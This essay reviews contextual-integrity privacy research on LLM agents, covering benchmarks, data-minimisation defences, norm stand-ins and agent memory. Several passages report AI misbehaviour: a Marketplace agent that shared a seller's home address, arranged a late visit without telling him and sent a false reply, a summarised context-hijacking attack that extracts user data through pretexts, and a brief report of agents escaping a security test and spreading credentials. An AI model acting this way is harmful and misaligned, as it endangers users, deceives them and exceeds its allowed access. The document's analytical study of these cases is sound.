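This follows from how the researchers built them. Fu and colleagues kept essential and sensitive items strictly apart. Guo and colleagues checked that the shareable information was enough to complete each task. In AgentCIBench, an agent can get full marks only if the required and forbidden lists do not overlap. A perfect minimiser, which sends exactly what each task needs, would therefore get a perfect score on all three without knowing any norms.

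Existing tests only partly cover the allergy case. A test that penalises withholding would penalise an agent that stays silent about the allergy, but only if the allergy were on the list of things to share. In the recruiting task, the shareable items include interview stage and work experience, which even a secretive agent might send. To distinguish appropriate flow from secrecy, a test needs many scenarios in which the agent should disclose something that looks very private. Paired scenarios would be better still, with the same diagnosis going to a doctor in one and an employer in the other. AgentCIBench comes closest to this, with 24 scenarios that target the choice of recipient.

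Leak rates are still useful. An agent that puts a criminal record in a routine hiring email has failed by any of the three standards, and the tests show that some current agents make this kind of mistake far more often than others. But a low leak rate doesn't establish that an agent understands why such a flow is wrong.

### Methods that share the minimum

If most tests reward minimisation, it makes sense that some early protective systems were designed for it. AirGapAgent, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks the system to reserve a table at a restaurant. The first model receives the task and all of the user's data, and selects the data needed for the task. The second model receives only that selection and communicates with the restaurant.

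The division protects against a third party that invents a pretext to get more of the user's data, because the second model cannot reveal data it does not have. Under this attack, which the researchers call context hijacking, an ordinary agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected only 45% of the user's data, down from 94% in normal conversation, while AirGapAgent protected 97%.

The second model also cannot reveal withheld information that turns out to matter. If the first model leaves a nut allergy out of the reservation, the second cannot mention it when the restaurant asks. In the pregnancy case, the system would instead share too much, because the first model would treat the absence as relevant to the manager's question and pass it on.

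Ngong and colleagues apply data minimisation to what people type into chatbots. A small model on the user's side reads the prompt before it is sent and identifies its subject and the kind of task. It then rewrites the prompt to leave out personal details that the task does not need. "My sister Anna, who teaches at the village school, has had a miscarriage. Help me write to her" might become "A close relative has had a miscarriage. Help me write to her." The chatbot can still help, and the company that runs it learns less about Anna.

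Minimisation is easier to defend here than for an agent that writes to many people. The recipient is always the chatbot's operator, and people have had little time to develop norms about what information such a company should receive. Without a settled norm, sending less is a reasonable default, and the user loses little if the answer is just as good.

That condition can fail badly. Goel and Gurevych tested a filter in which a separate model, with no access to the task, deleted doubtful items from an agent's draft. On average across three agents, the filter cut the leak rate from 37.7% to 10.2%, but it also cut the share of messages with all the required content from 63.3% to 22.5%.

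The same experiment directly compares the two standards, which is rare. One set of agents was told to read only the fields the task required, which is plain minimisation. Another had to name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing. The average engaged leak rate fell from 51.7% to 19.0% with the first instruction and to 16.2% with the second, and both instructions also raised the share of complete messages. The difference between the two leak rates is small, but it could hardly have been large, because no task in the test needs a forbidden item.

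### Whether to give up the older notions

Nissenbaum rejects any definition of privacy as secrecy or minimisation, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu follow her. Others who work with the theory are less sure that these notions should be dropped. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises two talks from June 2026 that defend a role for each notion.

Noah Apthorpe, a computer scientist at Colgate University, argued that contextual integrity and minimisation reveal different faults because organisations can cheat them in different ways. A company can get around contextual integrity by shaping what people expect, which Apthorpe calls "context gaming". For example, a misleading interface can make an odd flow look normal. A company can get around minimisation by defining its purpose so broadly that almost any data become necessary. If it defines its service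 as "personalised advertising", it can claim to need a great deal of data, and users' expectations may limit it where the principle of necessity does not. When users have grown used to an intrusive practice, critics can still ask whether the service needs the data.

Nissenbaum's full theory of contextual integrity already has a remedy for manipulated expectations, the legitimacy test. But almost no study of language models applies it. A separate check on necessity fills this gap in work that considers only people's expectations, even if necessity is not part of the definition of privacy.

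Sophia Wushanley, of the University of Michigan, defended something closer to the secrecy view. In this account, disputes about privacy are usually about whether to stop a flow. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient has an infectious disease must decide whether to tell the public health authorities or the people the patient may have exposed. Wushanley would accept that privacy often works as a constraint on sharing, and that a loss of privacy can be justified when other goods outweigh it. Members of the audience objected that the absence of a flow is not by itself privacy, which concerns legitimate barriers to access rather than mere concealment.

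The two sides could agree completely about what the doctor should do, but they disagree about how to describe it. If reporting the disease is appropriate, Nissenbaum's theory implies that the patient has lost no privacy, whereas Wushanley can say that the patient has lost some for a good reason. One practical advantage of the second description is that it still treats the disclosure as a loss, so the doctor has a reason to warn an exposed person without naming the patient, even if naming the patient would also be permissible. Nissenbaum can reach the same advice by treating the anonymous warning as a different flow with a better claim to legitimacy, but she has to look for that alternative. The disadvantage of the second description is that even a patient who tells a doctor about an allergy loses privacy, which led Nissenbaum to drop the older view.

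### An agent gives out a home address

An incident in September 2026 shows how the three standards apply to a real agent. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without telling him. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb was out. According to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026), the *Guardian* reviewed the messages and reported that the buyer waited about 20 minutes.

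Robb had entered the address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, as *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026) also reports. The permission was "Allow Always", which Robb later learned covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. Meta told reporters that Muse usually asks for permission, according to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

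In the theory's terms, the sender was Muse, writing as Robb. The recipient was a prospective buyer, the subject was Robb and the information type was his home address. All four are ordinary, since people who sell things from home do tell buyers where to come. The problem is the transmission principle. A seller normally gives out the address after agreeing to a particular visit, and can refuse if the buyer seems odd or the hour is late. The flow is acceptable because the seller makes that decision. Muse gave out the address under a standing permission to reply to messages, so Robb did not get to decide about this buyer and this evening.

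A secrecy test that treats home addresses as protected would rightly count a leak, but for a poor reason, since it would also count one if Robb had approved the visit. Minimisation misses the problem because a buyer needs an address to collect a keyboard.

A leak rate would also miss two other faults. Muse didn't tell Robb that a stranger was coming, though any seller would expect a helper to pass that on. And the message "Yep, I'm here!" was false, so it leaked nothing. An honest reply would also have been awkward, because it would have told a stranger at the door that the flat was empty.

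EconoTimes reports that David Singleton, an executive at Meta, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb complained about how much the permission allowed, and did not dispute that it was on. Meta's answer fits the view of privacy as control. It also shows why Nissenbaum thought that view inadequate, because a setting for replies to messages is weak evidence of consent to a visit.

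More frequent prompts would have helped Robb, but earlier research cited in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that people who faced too many prompts granted more than they should. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents, not including Muse, and found that the agents tended either to interrupt users constantly or to leave decisions to an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. According to Robb, Meta plans to make the Marketplace prompt clearer. It would be more useful to tie the permission to the flow, so that Muse could answer questions about the keyboard freely but had to ask before giving anyone the address.

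## Laws, surveys and model judgements used in place of norms

To count leaks, researchers must first decide which disclosures are inappropriate. For example, before they can penalise an agent for telling a manager about an employee's Crohn's disease, they have to decide that the manager should not have received the diagnosis. In the theory, the norms of the workplace determine this. But nobody keeps a register of workplace norms, so researchers use norm stand-ins: a statute, a survey, their own judgement or the judgement of another language model. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu failed all nine studies on T2 because they relied on these stand-ins.

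A norm exists only if people in a context share it, whereas a preference belongs to one person, and a law holds because an authority enacted it, whatever people expect. A teacher may want to amuse friends with a pupil's terrible essay, and might face no legal penalty for it, while knowing that teachers don't do that. Norms, laws and preferences coincide often enough that a stand-in for the norm works much of the time, but a test that uses only the stand-in can't show where the two differ.

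### Statutes

A statute is the easiest of the four stand-ins to defend, because it has a definite text that anyone can look up, and courts have applied it to real disputes and published their reasons.

*GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "norms" to mean regulations and legal clauses. The researchers had GPT-4 sort the clauses of HIPAA's Privacy Rule into those that permit a flow, those that forbid one and the rest. GPT-4 then wrote a short case for each of 269 permitting and 40 forbidding clauses. The researchers trained four small open models on these cases and on 309 real ones to which HIPAA did not apply. They then tested the models on 214 other American court cases, half of them about HIPAA. Each model had to decide whether HIPAA applied and, if so, whether it permitted the flow.

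After training, the best model was right about whether HIPAA applied in 99.5% of cases. Whether HIPAA permitted the flow is closer to a question about privacy. Results on that question should be compared with 81.3%, the score for always answering "permitted", because HIPAA permitted the flow in 87 of the 107 relevant cases.

| Does HIPAA permit the flow? | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
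|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 46.7% | 69.2% | 40.8 | 58.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 56.1% | 79.4% | 47.1 | 59.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5% | 75.7% | 49.0 | 67.0 |
| Llama2-13B | 65.4% | 76.6% | 56.7 | 64.8 |
| Always "permitted" | 81.3% | 81.3% | 44.8 | 44.8 |

No trained model was as accurate as always giving the same answer. Macro F1 is a fairer measure because it gives the few forbidden cases as much total weight as the many permitted ones. By that measure, training clearly helped, but the models were still far from reliable.

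*Privacy Checklist* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gave models the relevant law to read instead of training them on it. GPT-4 parsed HIPAA into 231 permitting and 32 forbidding norms, and two of the researchers and a law student corrected the result. The team also built a chart of roles that linked a word like "surgeon" to HIPAA's term "covered entity". For each court case, the system looked up clauses that seemed relevant and added them to the prompt. This raised average accuracy on the real cases by roughly 6 to 18 points over prompts without the law.

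The gain came mostly from recognising permitted flows. Llama-3-8B reached its best overall accuracy with one of the lookup methods, but with that method it identified only 9 of the 20 violations, compared with 11 when it was given no law. Li and colleagues read the failures and found that models tended to treat any condition the case did not mention as met. For example, if a clause permits disclosure with the patient's authorisation, a model may treat the authorisation as given. Llama-3-8B also scored 95.5% on cases invented by GPT-4 and 87.9% on real ones. The researchers judged many of the invented stories to be naive and unrealistic, so benchmarks that contain only invented cases may overstate how well models handle real ones.

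Those models are now outdated, but *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) continued the approach with a larger benchmark. It contains 6,351 cases under HIPAA, the GDPR, the European Union's AI Act and various American laws, each labelled permitted, prohibited or not applicable. The best of six models scored 92.0% on the GDPR cases and 78.2% on the AI Act cases.

The high GDPR score is hard to interpret because of where the labels come from. The 2,462 prohibited cases are real, while the permitted ones are 675 samples from companies' privacy policies, plus invented vignettes. The researchers reason that large companies draft their policies carefully to comply with the law. That may be true, but a company's description of its own conduct doesn't establish that the conduct is lawful, let alone appropriate. A model could also score well by learning to distinguish legal case reports from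 corporate prose.

Even with perfect labels, using a statute in place of a norm would give the wrong answer where the two differ. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. A benchmark that used the statute as its answer key would label the photograph "permitted" and mark a model wrong for objecting.

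In other cases the law does not apply. HIPAA mainly binds health-care providers, health plans and clearinghouses that process their data. An agent that writes emails for an office worker is none of these, so if it told the whole department about the worker's Crohn's disease, the correct label would be "not applicable". The same is true of much of what an assistant does with its user's inbox.

In *PrivaCI-Bench*, Li and colleagues accept that a lawful flow can still violate privacy, but argue that unwritten norms are implicit, subjective and very hard to agree on completely across regions and cultures, and that the law can serve as a "minimum baseline". This defence is sensible, but relying on the law limits what a score can show. Approving of flows that courts have ruled illegal is a serious fault in a model, but avoiding that fault shows only that the model knows some law.

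### Survey averages

Surveys at least record people's own judgements. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum's 2016 survey, from which ConfAIde took its template, used factorial vignettes, which are fixed texts with blanks for details such as the recipient and the purpose. A computer fills each blank at random from a list, and every respondent rates a few dozen of the resulting flows. Because the blanks vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects the rating, such as how much worse people rate a flow when an advertiser replaces a doctor and everything else stays the same.

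Earlier surveys asked how sensitive people found a type of information without specifying who would get it or why. Martin and Nissenbaum designed their survey to show that this omission was important. According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, Martin and Nissenbaum deliberately asked for individual preferences so that they could compare their results with those of earlier surveys. The method is good for finding out which features of an information flow matter to people, but ConfAIde used it to set a standard of appropriateness for judging a model's ratings.

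A norm must be shared, and an average can hide whether people agree. On a scale from 0 to 100, a mean of 50 may come from a population in which everyone answers around 50, which suggests a weak norm or none. It may also come from a population that disagrees sharply, with half answering 0 and half answering 100. A benchmark that stores only the mean treats these populations alike.

Ratings can mislead even when they are nearly unanimous. For instance, almost all patients might rate the mandatory reporting of infectious diseases as inappropriate, although it serves the purposes of health care. If their ratings were used as the correct answers, a model that rated the reporting as appropriate would be marked wrong, even though the theory supports that answer.

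Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, used vignettes to look for norms in an area where people have had little time to form them. They asked 300 American ChatGPT users to each rate 30 flows in which someone shared the user's ChatGPT conversations. They varied the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, the topic of the conversations, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. On average, participants rated the flows 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

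| Change to the flow | Effect on appropriateness | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Big technology company as recipient, instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

The conditions of the transfer had a small effect, while recipient, purpose, topic and country had no detectable effect. This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which treats the recipient as one of five essential parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to all such sharing, or may care about distinctions that the study did not test.

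Another possible explanation is that some participants read the vignettes too quickly. In a pilot, the researchers made participants spend at least five seconds on each vignette, a paragraph with seven changing parts. The survey then took notably longer, so some people had evidently been spending less time than that. Participants disliked the delay, and the researchers dropped it. Filling in the vignettes at random also produces some very strange flows, such as a charitable foundation in China receiving a person's chats in order to personalise advertising. People are unlikely to have a norm for such a flow.

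The ratings also varied widely. The standard deviation for appropriateness was 31.3, compared with about 29 for ratings spread evenly over the whole scale. Changes to the vignettes moved ratings by only a few points, so most of this spread must come from disagreement between people or from inconsistent answers. The sample had too many men, Democrats and graduates to represent the United States, and people in other countries may answer differently. For these reasons, the figure of 37.6 is a poor candidate for a norm, although the preference for being asked first seems real.

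In the same survey, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT. Under contextual integrity, these results can be consistent, because telling a chatbot about a symptom is a different flow from passing that conversation on to an insurer. Tran and colleagues instead see a disconnect between concern and behaviour.

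People may also call a practice acceptable because they can't avoid it. In a study that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 pupils in grades 9 to 12 about the software their schools use. Most pupils were comfortable with software collecting academic data for academic purposes. They tended to assume that anything their school had adopted was safe, which Chanenson and Chetty call a "school halo effect". They were most comfortable with parents seeing their data and much less comfortable with classmates seeing it.

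Pupils often have no choice about this software, and Chanenson and Chetty warn that their apparent acceptance may sometimes be compliance. A survey would still record a favourable rating, and a benchmark built on the survey would treat that rating as a norm. Nineteen interviews can't establish how common such compliance is. But about half the pupils felt uneasy about tools that track devices or monitor behaviour, which suggests they were not resigned to everything and makes their comfort with ordinary coursework data somewhat more credible.

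### The researchers' own labels

Some researchers label the flows themselves, as some of the CI-Bench researchers did. They avoid running a survey and can consider details that no statute mentions. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had eight annotators rate the flows for their form-filling assistant, and asked them what people in general expect rather than what they themselves prefer.

Eight people are enough when nearly everybody agrees, but far too few when opinion is divided. If 60% of a population consider a flow appropriate, a random sample of eight people voting yes or no will produce a majority for "appropriate" only about 59% of the time. They will tie 23% of the time and reach the opposite verdict 17% of the time. Real annotators are also not a random sample. They may be colleagues of similar age and education, in which case adding more of them would mostly repeat the same opinion.

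The disputed flows are also where a test most needs an answer key. Hardly anyone needs a benchmark to know that an agent should not post its user's credit card number. It is less clear whether hotel staff may know a guest's preferences, as the disputed labels in AgentCIScope showed.

### Verdicts of other models

Language models can label thousands of flows in an afternoon, so many recent benchmarks rely on them. For example, *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios in which one person's agent holds another person's data and a third party asks for it. The researchers took the sensitive items from PrivacyLens and had GPT-5 add items that the agent could properly share. In one scenario, an assistant's agent may tell a colleague when a meeting takes place but not reveal the ID number of the woman who will attend it. Each of the 115 scenarios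 has one to three items of either kind.

Wen and colleagues then had four other models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B, label every item in the scenarios as shareable or not. The stated aim was to make sure that the norms were "reasonable for most LLMs". Each model matched the original labels at least 96% of the time for both shareable and non-shareable items. The researchers also checked every scenario by hand.

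The check achieves that modest aim. It catches slips and items whose status nobody could infer from the scenario, but it does not show that any group of people holds the norm. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, and three of the five, counting GPT-5, come from OpenAI. They may therefore agree because they share an error, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

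Checking whether the models agree would not reveal a bias they all share. If they had all learned to treat health information as secret, they might all mark a penicillin allergy as unshareable, and agreement would be just as high. High agreement may also mean only that the items were easy, such as telling a meeting time from an ID number.

Mistakes in the labels matter more when researchers train models on them. Wen and colleagues used their labels to reward a model for its advice to an agent, so the model would learn any mistakes they contained.

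Some findings hold whether or not the labels match anyone's norms. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-mini put 97% of the sensitive items in the right category. But when the same model ran the agent without any added protection, and another agent asked for the data, it protected only 37% of such items in the 100 test scenarios. This is a real defect because the agent disclosed things that the model itself classed as unshareable. A test can show that an agent's behavior is inconsistent with labels made by models, but it needs some evidence about people's norms to show that a disclosure was inappropriate.

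### What would make a stand-in better

Researchers can fairly reply that every method uses a stand-in for the norm, since a norm may be unspoken and even a perfect survey records only what people say about it. This also applies to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, who accept surveys as a starting point and suggest that agreement on norms might require deliberation among academic researchers, government representatives and industry professionals. Such a panel's conclusions might be better reasoned than a survey average, but they would still be a stand-in. The critics' examples of panel members also include no patients, pupils or employees, whose expectations are part of what makes a norm.

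So it is useful to ask how good a given stand-in is, and researchers could do a good deal to improve theirs. Suppose a benchmark includes software that sends a head teacher a list of the searches a pupil makes on a school laptop. Researchers should survey pupils, parents and teachers at schools with such software, because they know the practice, rather than a general panel of adults. They should name these groups as the benchmark's population and report each group's answers separately, since a flow that head teachers like and pupils detest has no settled norm.

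Researchers should also publish the distribution of answers. If 55% of respondents approve of the flow and 45% object, a model whose answer matches the 45% has not made a mistake, and the researchers could leave the item out of the score or mark it as disputed. They should also ask pupils whether they would stop the monitoring if they could, because a high rating from pupils who would stop it is a sign of compliance.

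The purposes of education also matter in judging this flow. Pupils who know that the head teacher reads their searches may stop looking up things they are ashamed not to know, or may use their phones instead. If so, the flow hinders learning, which counts against it even if most people have got used to it. Ratings cannot reveal this effect, so researchers have to observe what pupils do.

No one could do all this for thousands of items, but researchers could do it for fifty and compare the results with the labels they got from a statute or a model. They would then know roughly how often those labels are wrong, and in which direction.

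## Social contexts compared with the tasks given to an assistant

A carefully surveyed norm doesn't help an agent that applies it in the wrong context. By "context", Nissenbaum means a social sphere such as work or health care, which existed long before the agent did. Most engineers who cite her usually mean whatever surrounds one task, such as the user's request, the recipient's address, the time of day and the documents the agent has open.

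### Two meanings of "context"

Armen Khatchatourov of Gustave Eiffel University compared the two meanings of "context" in a paper summarised in PrivaCI (2025), the report of an annual symposium on contextual integrity. In the theory, people build contexts together, and the norms of a context are fairly stable and can be understood by the people in it. In computer science, a context is a set of measurable features. The system infers the context and acts on it, generally without telling the user. Khatchatourov argues that each generation of AI, from hand-written rules to machine learning, has tried to model context and failed. Software that switches between contexts by itself also takes away people's say in where one context ends and the next begins.

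The argument is historical and comes with no experiments, and today's models recognise social settings far better than the older systems did. But the complaint about participation still applies, because even a system that always guessed the context correctly could leave users unable to find out what it had guessed, or to object.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026), a system that makes an agent reason about privacy before it acts, clearly illustrates the engineer's meaning. Each sensitive fact has an "allow-set" of recipients who may receive it, which the agent can't see and must infer from the social context. The agent labels each planned flow with the five parameters, but a failure means only that a fact reached someone outside its allow-set. The set can't specify the conditions under which a recipient may learn the fact. In many workplaces, for example, a manager may properly learn that an employee has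 Crohn's disease only when the employee asks for different hours because of it.

A task also lacks the purposes of a social sphere. Its goal is the user's own, and can establish only which facts would help to achieve it, which leads back to data minimisation. The purposes of a social sphere such as health care can count against what a user, an employer or even a patient wants.

For the original sick-day message, the two readings give the same verdict. They come apart when the request changes a little:

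| Situation | Context as features of the task | Context as a social sphere |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks the agent to report an absence until Thursday | Leave out the diagnosis, which the message does not need | Leave out the diagnosis, which managers do not expect |
| The employee asks for a message that will convince the manager the illness is real | Include the diagnosis, which is the most convincing fact available | Leave out the diagnosis unless the employee chooses to reveal it |
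| The manager asks "What's wrong, you poor thing?" on WhatsApp at nine in the evening | Possibly include it, because this looks like a chat between friends | Leave it out, because the manager is still the manager |

Khatchatourov worries about switches like the one in the WhatsApp case. The agent starts treating the conversation as one between friends rather than colleagues because of the app, the time of day and the warm tone, and the employee has no part in the decision. The two may be friends, and Khatchatourov thinks the theory should allow for more fluid boundaries than it usually does. People do turn colleagues into friends by confiding in them. But the employee should decide whether to do that, so the agent ought to ask them.

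### A helper with no settled role

Privacy norms depend on roles, and it is not clear what role an assistant has. If an employee reads the agent's draft and presses "send", the employee is the sender and the agent is little more than a writing tool. Once the agent decides what to include, it is more like a secretary, who may open the boss's post but knows not to repeat what is in it.

A secretary usually works in one office, but the same AI assistant may write to a manager, fill in a school form and argue with an insurer in a single day. People in these contexts expect different things of a helper. A school may want details of a child's illness, while the insurer should perhaps receive only what its form asks for.

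The assistant also belongs to a company, and the user's words have usually gone to that company's servers before the assistant sends anything to the manager. This is a separate flow with a different recipient. Nissenbaum, Shvartzshnaider and Apthorpe opened a discussion of agents at the June 2026 symposium. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that participants worried the word "agent" can obscure who is acting and whose interests the system serves. A user who thinks of the assistant as a loyal secretary may overlook the company's commercial interest in the conversation.

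Treating the task as the unit of analysis can also hide who receives the user's information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to book a table. The booking fails, and the agent tries somewhere else. The user sees one completed task, but the first restaurant still has the address.

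### Memory that carries facts between contexts

The leak tests described earlier mostly start each task from scratch. But many assistants now have a memory that stores facts from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones. CIMemories, a benchmark that Mireshghallah and colleagues released in 2025, tests what models do with these facts.

According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used the benchmark, each invented user has a detailed profile whose facts are put into the model's memory. The model then receives tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. For each pair of a fact and a task, a label states whether sharing the fact would be inappropriate, as sharing a medical history would be in a loan application. The same fact can be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another, so a model can't do well by always keeping certain types of information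 secret.

The main measure is the share of facts that a model reveals where it should not. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), this share was 69% for the worst frontier model tested. Another measure, Violation@5, covers many tasks for the same user and counts a fact as leaked if the model has ever revealed it inappropriately. *It Takes Two* (2026) applied this measure to a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After 48 tasks, the model had leaked about 26% of the facts, compared with about 21% for a version trained with an earlier method for contextual integrity and less than 5% for one trained with the paper's own method.

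Very rare leaks can add up to a figure like 26%. If a model has the same small chance *p* of leaking a given fact in each task, and the leaks are independent, then after *n* tasks

*share of facts ever leaked = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 0.6% and *n* at 48, the share is about 25%. Such a model would score very well on a test with one task per user, but someone who used it daily for two months would probably have had many facts exposed.

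Under this formula, a leaked fact stays in the count however well the model behaves afterwards, so the rising curve does not mean that the model gets worse with use. The same caution applies to Mireshghallah's (2025) talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, which reported that leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries when models had access to stored data. To show deterioration, researchers would have to find that leaks *per task* increase as the memory fills up.

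Part of the problem may be how assistants store facts. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* points out that earlier work treats memory as a flat list of text, so the model must infer what is relevant each time. Such a list might contain "has Crohn's disease" next to "prefers aisle seats", with no record that the user mentioned the disease while asking for medical advice. The model must then also infer the norms under which the user shared the fact.

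### Harm from a chain of lawful steps

Memory can cause harm even if no single step looks wrong. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, call such a harm "compositional" if it meets three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful taken by itself.
2. Each step is necessary, so that removing any one would have prevented the harm.
3. The whole chain takes information out of the setting where the person shared it, against that setting's norms or a legal rule that protects the information, and this has a real effect on the person.

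Their example is a cancer survivor in a country where the law allows people not to declare a past diagnosis to insurers. Using a chatbot with memory switched on, the survivor mentions a fear that the cancer will return, and later asks for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft answers don't mention cancer, but they do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The survivor submits them, and the insurer's software rates the survivor as a higher risk.

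KC and colleagues consider the objection that the second step is already unlawful, because the GDPR limits a company's use of data to the purposes for which it collected them. They reply that the chatbot's stated purpose, "personalised assistance", covers the questionnaire. Apthorpe found the same weakness in data minimisation.

Contextual integrity does better than the law here, and perhaps better than the word "compositional" suggests. An evaluator who described the second flow in full would list the insurer as the recipient and signs of a past cancer as the information type, and could object then without auditing the whole chain. But the evaluator would first have to recognize that "health-related career break" is a sign of cancer, which someone who read only the questionnaire might well miss. KC and colleagues make a legal argument about the European Union and ran no experiments, so their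 example shows that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

KC and colleagues also apply the theory to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left notes in shared file storage, where agents working on other tasks found them, and exposed credentials spread this way. They regard this as a very simple breach of contextual integrity, because information from one task became available in others. But this uses "context" in the engineer's sense, since the agents' tasks were not separate social spheres. The spread of credentials among those tasks would be a security failure even if no privacy norm existed.

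### One privacy tool or separate assistants

If the problem is that one assistant serves every social sphere, one remedy is to have several assistants. Ganesh and colleagues reach this conclusion from their review of privacy tools for chatbots. They selected 31 papers from the 228 in four surveys, and 25 of the 31 don't specify a particular use.

Five of the other six papers name only a kind of task, such as summarising text or answering email. The sixth, on clinical notes, names something that belongs to a social sphere. By the theory's standard, nearly the whole sample therefore lacks a context. The sample leaves out a lot of recent work, because it depends on what the surveys covered and excludes agents that disclose data to third parties.

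Ganesh and colleagues think general-purpose models made this neglect tempting. Developers used to build each system for one use, so they could choose privacy protection to suit it. A chatbot has no single use, so it is easiest to build one protection for everything. They argue that no such protection can combine strong guarantees, good answers, low cost, ease of use and suitability for every domain. For instance, a tool that adapts to every domain is hard to use because it requires users to understand a good deal about privacy.

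They illustrate this with three imaginary users:

- **Tao** wants quick help with casual emails. Deleting identifying details is enough, and anything slower or less accurate would be a nuisance.
- **Sasha** works with a company's confidential documents and needs accurate answers. Computing on encrypted text might suit the company, which can bear some of the cost.
- **Avery** is planning for a marathon, worries about targeted advertising and will check the answers anyway. Adding random noise to the prompt could work.

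Each technique suits one of the three and fails the other two. This is good evidence against relying on a single technique, but one system could still offer all three techniques and choose between them. Whether that would work depends on how well the system recognises the situation.

Ganesh and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people need some general protection, because a separate tool for every context would leave them with too many choices. They accept that a baseline is useful if its makers state its limits clearly. The second is that the field is young and will become more specialised as it matures. They reply that companies are already selling "one-stop" products. The third, and the most serious for an assistant built on a current model, is that models can learn to recognise contexts. They mostly defer to earlier work by Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, who hold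 that technology needs wider social efforts alongside it. That reply is persuasive where norms are unsettled, since no model can recognise a norm that people have not formed, but it is less persuasive for an email to one's manager, where a current model can easily recognise the context.

The separate deployments they propose would work well for the sick-day message, because an office assistant that had never received the clinic's letter couldn't leak the diagnosis. Developers can enforce this boundary by design, for example with the separate credentials for work and personal assistants proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). When the office needs a fact about the employee's health, the employee has to provide it themselves. This is a nuisance, but it gives the employee the say that Khatchatourov found missing.

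The boundaries of a product still differ from those of a social context. The cancer survivor could confide in a health chatbot and then ask it about the insurance questionnaire, since both conversations are about health. The chatbot's memory would then carry the same hints to the insurer.

### Whether agents call for a new theory

Jenkins and colleagues report on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where 30 experts discussed the security and privacy of agents. The experts disagreed about whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity. Some wanted to discard it because agents do not yet operate in a space with well-defined norms. Others thought its basic intuition was sound and wanted new ways to apply it. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that the basic concepts of privacy research, including contextual integrity, need "reconceptualisation rather than refinement",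 though they do not insist on abandoning the theory.

Their main reason is that agents act in many contexts at once and help shape the norms by which others judge them. This is a real difficulty, but they give no example of a flow that the theory cannot evaluate. Their evidence is a record of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed.

Prégent (2025) makes a more general objection in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*. The theory judges a new system by the norms of an established context, so Prégent argues that it can't assess technologies that severely disrupt established practices. Nissenbaum partly answers this by allowing evaluators to go straight to interests, values and purposes when a flow has no precedent, but they still need to know which purposes apply. Confiding in a chatbot is a little like keeping a diary, talking to a friend and seeing a therapist,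 and these have different purposes.

A more conservative position in the ethics of technology is that existing contexts already supply most of the norms AI needs. On this view, developers make a mistake when they treat AI as morally new and ignore the norms and virtues that people in medicine or teaching have developed over a long time. Work on "AI ethics" can make this mistake seem respectable by inventing new principles instead. The position is only moderately conservative, because it allows norms to change as long as people start from existing ones.

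This is convincing for what an agent sends to other people, because the manager's expectations about diagnoses are the same whether a person or an agent typed the message. It is less convincing for what the user tells the assistant and what the assistant remembers. No older role combines a secretary's access and a confidant's intimacy with ownership by a company, so the case for new theoretical work is strongest here.

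Nissenbaum's recent work points towards extending the theory. Participants in a symposium panel that included her valued the theory's attention to flows and community norms, but suggested that agents may require new ways of mapping flows. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider say the problems are growing more complex but are not necessarily entirely new, though they also report repeated doubts about whether the theory is sufficient.

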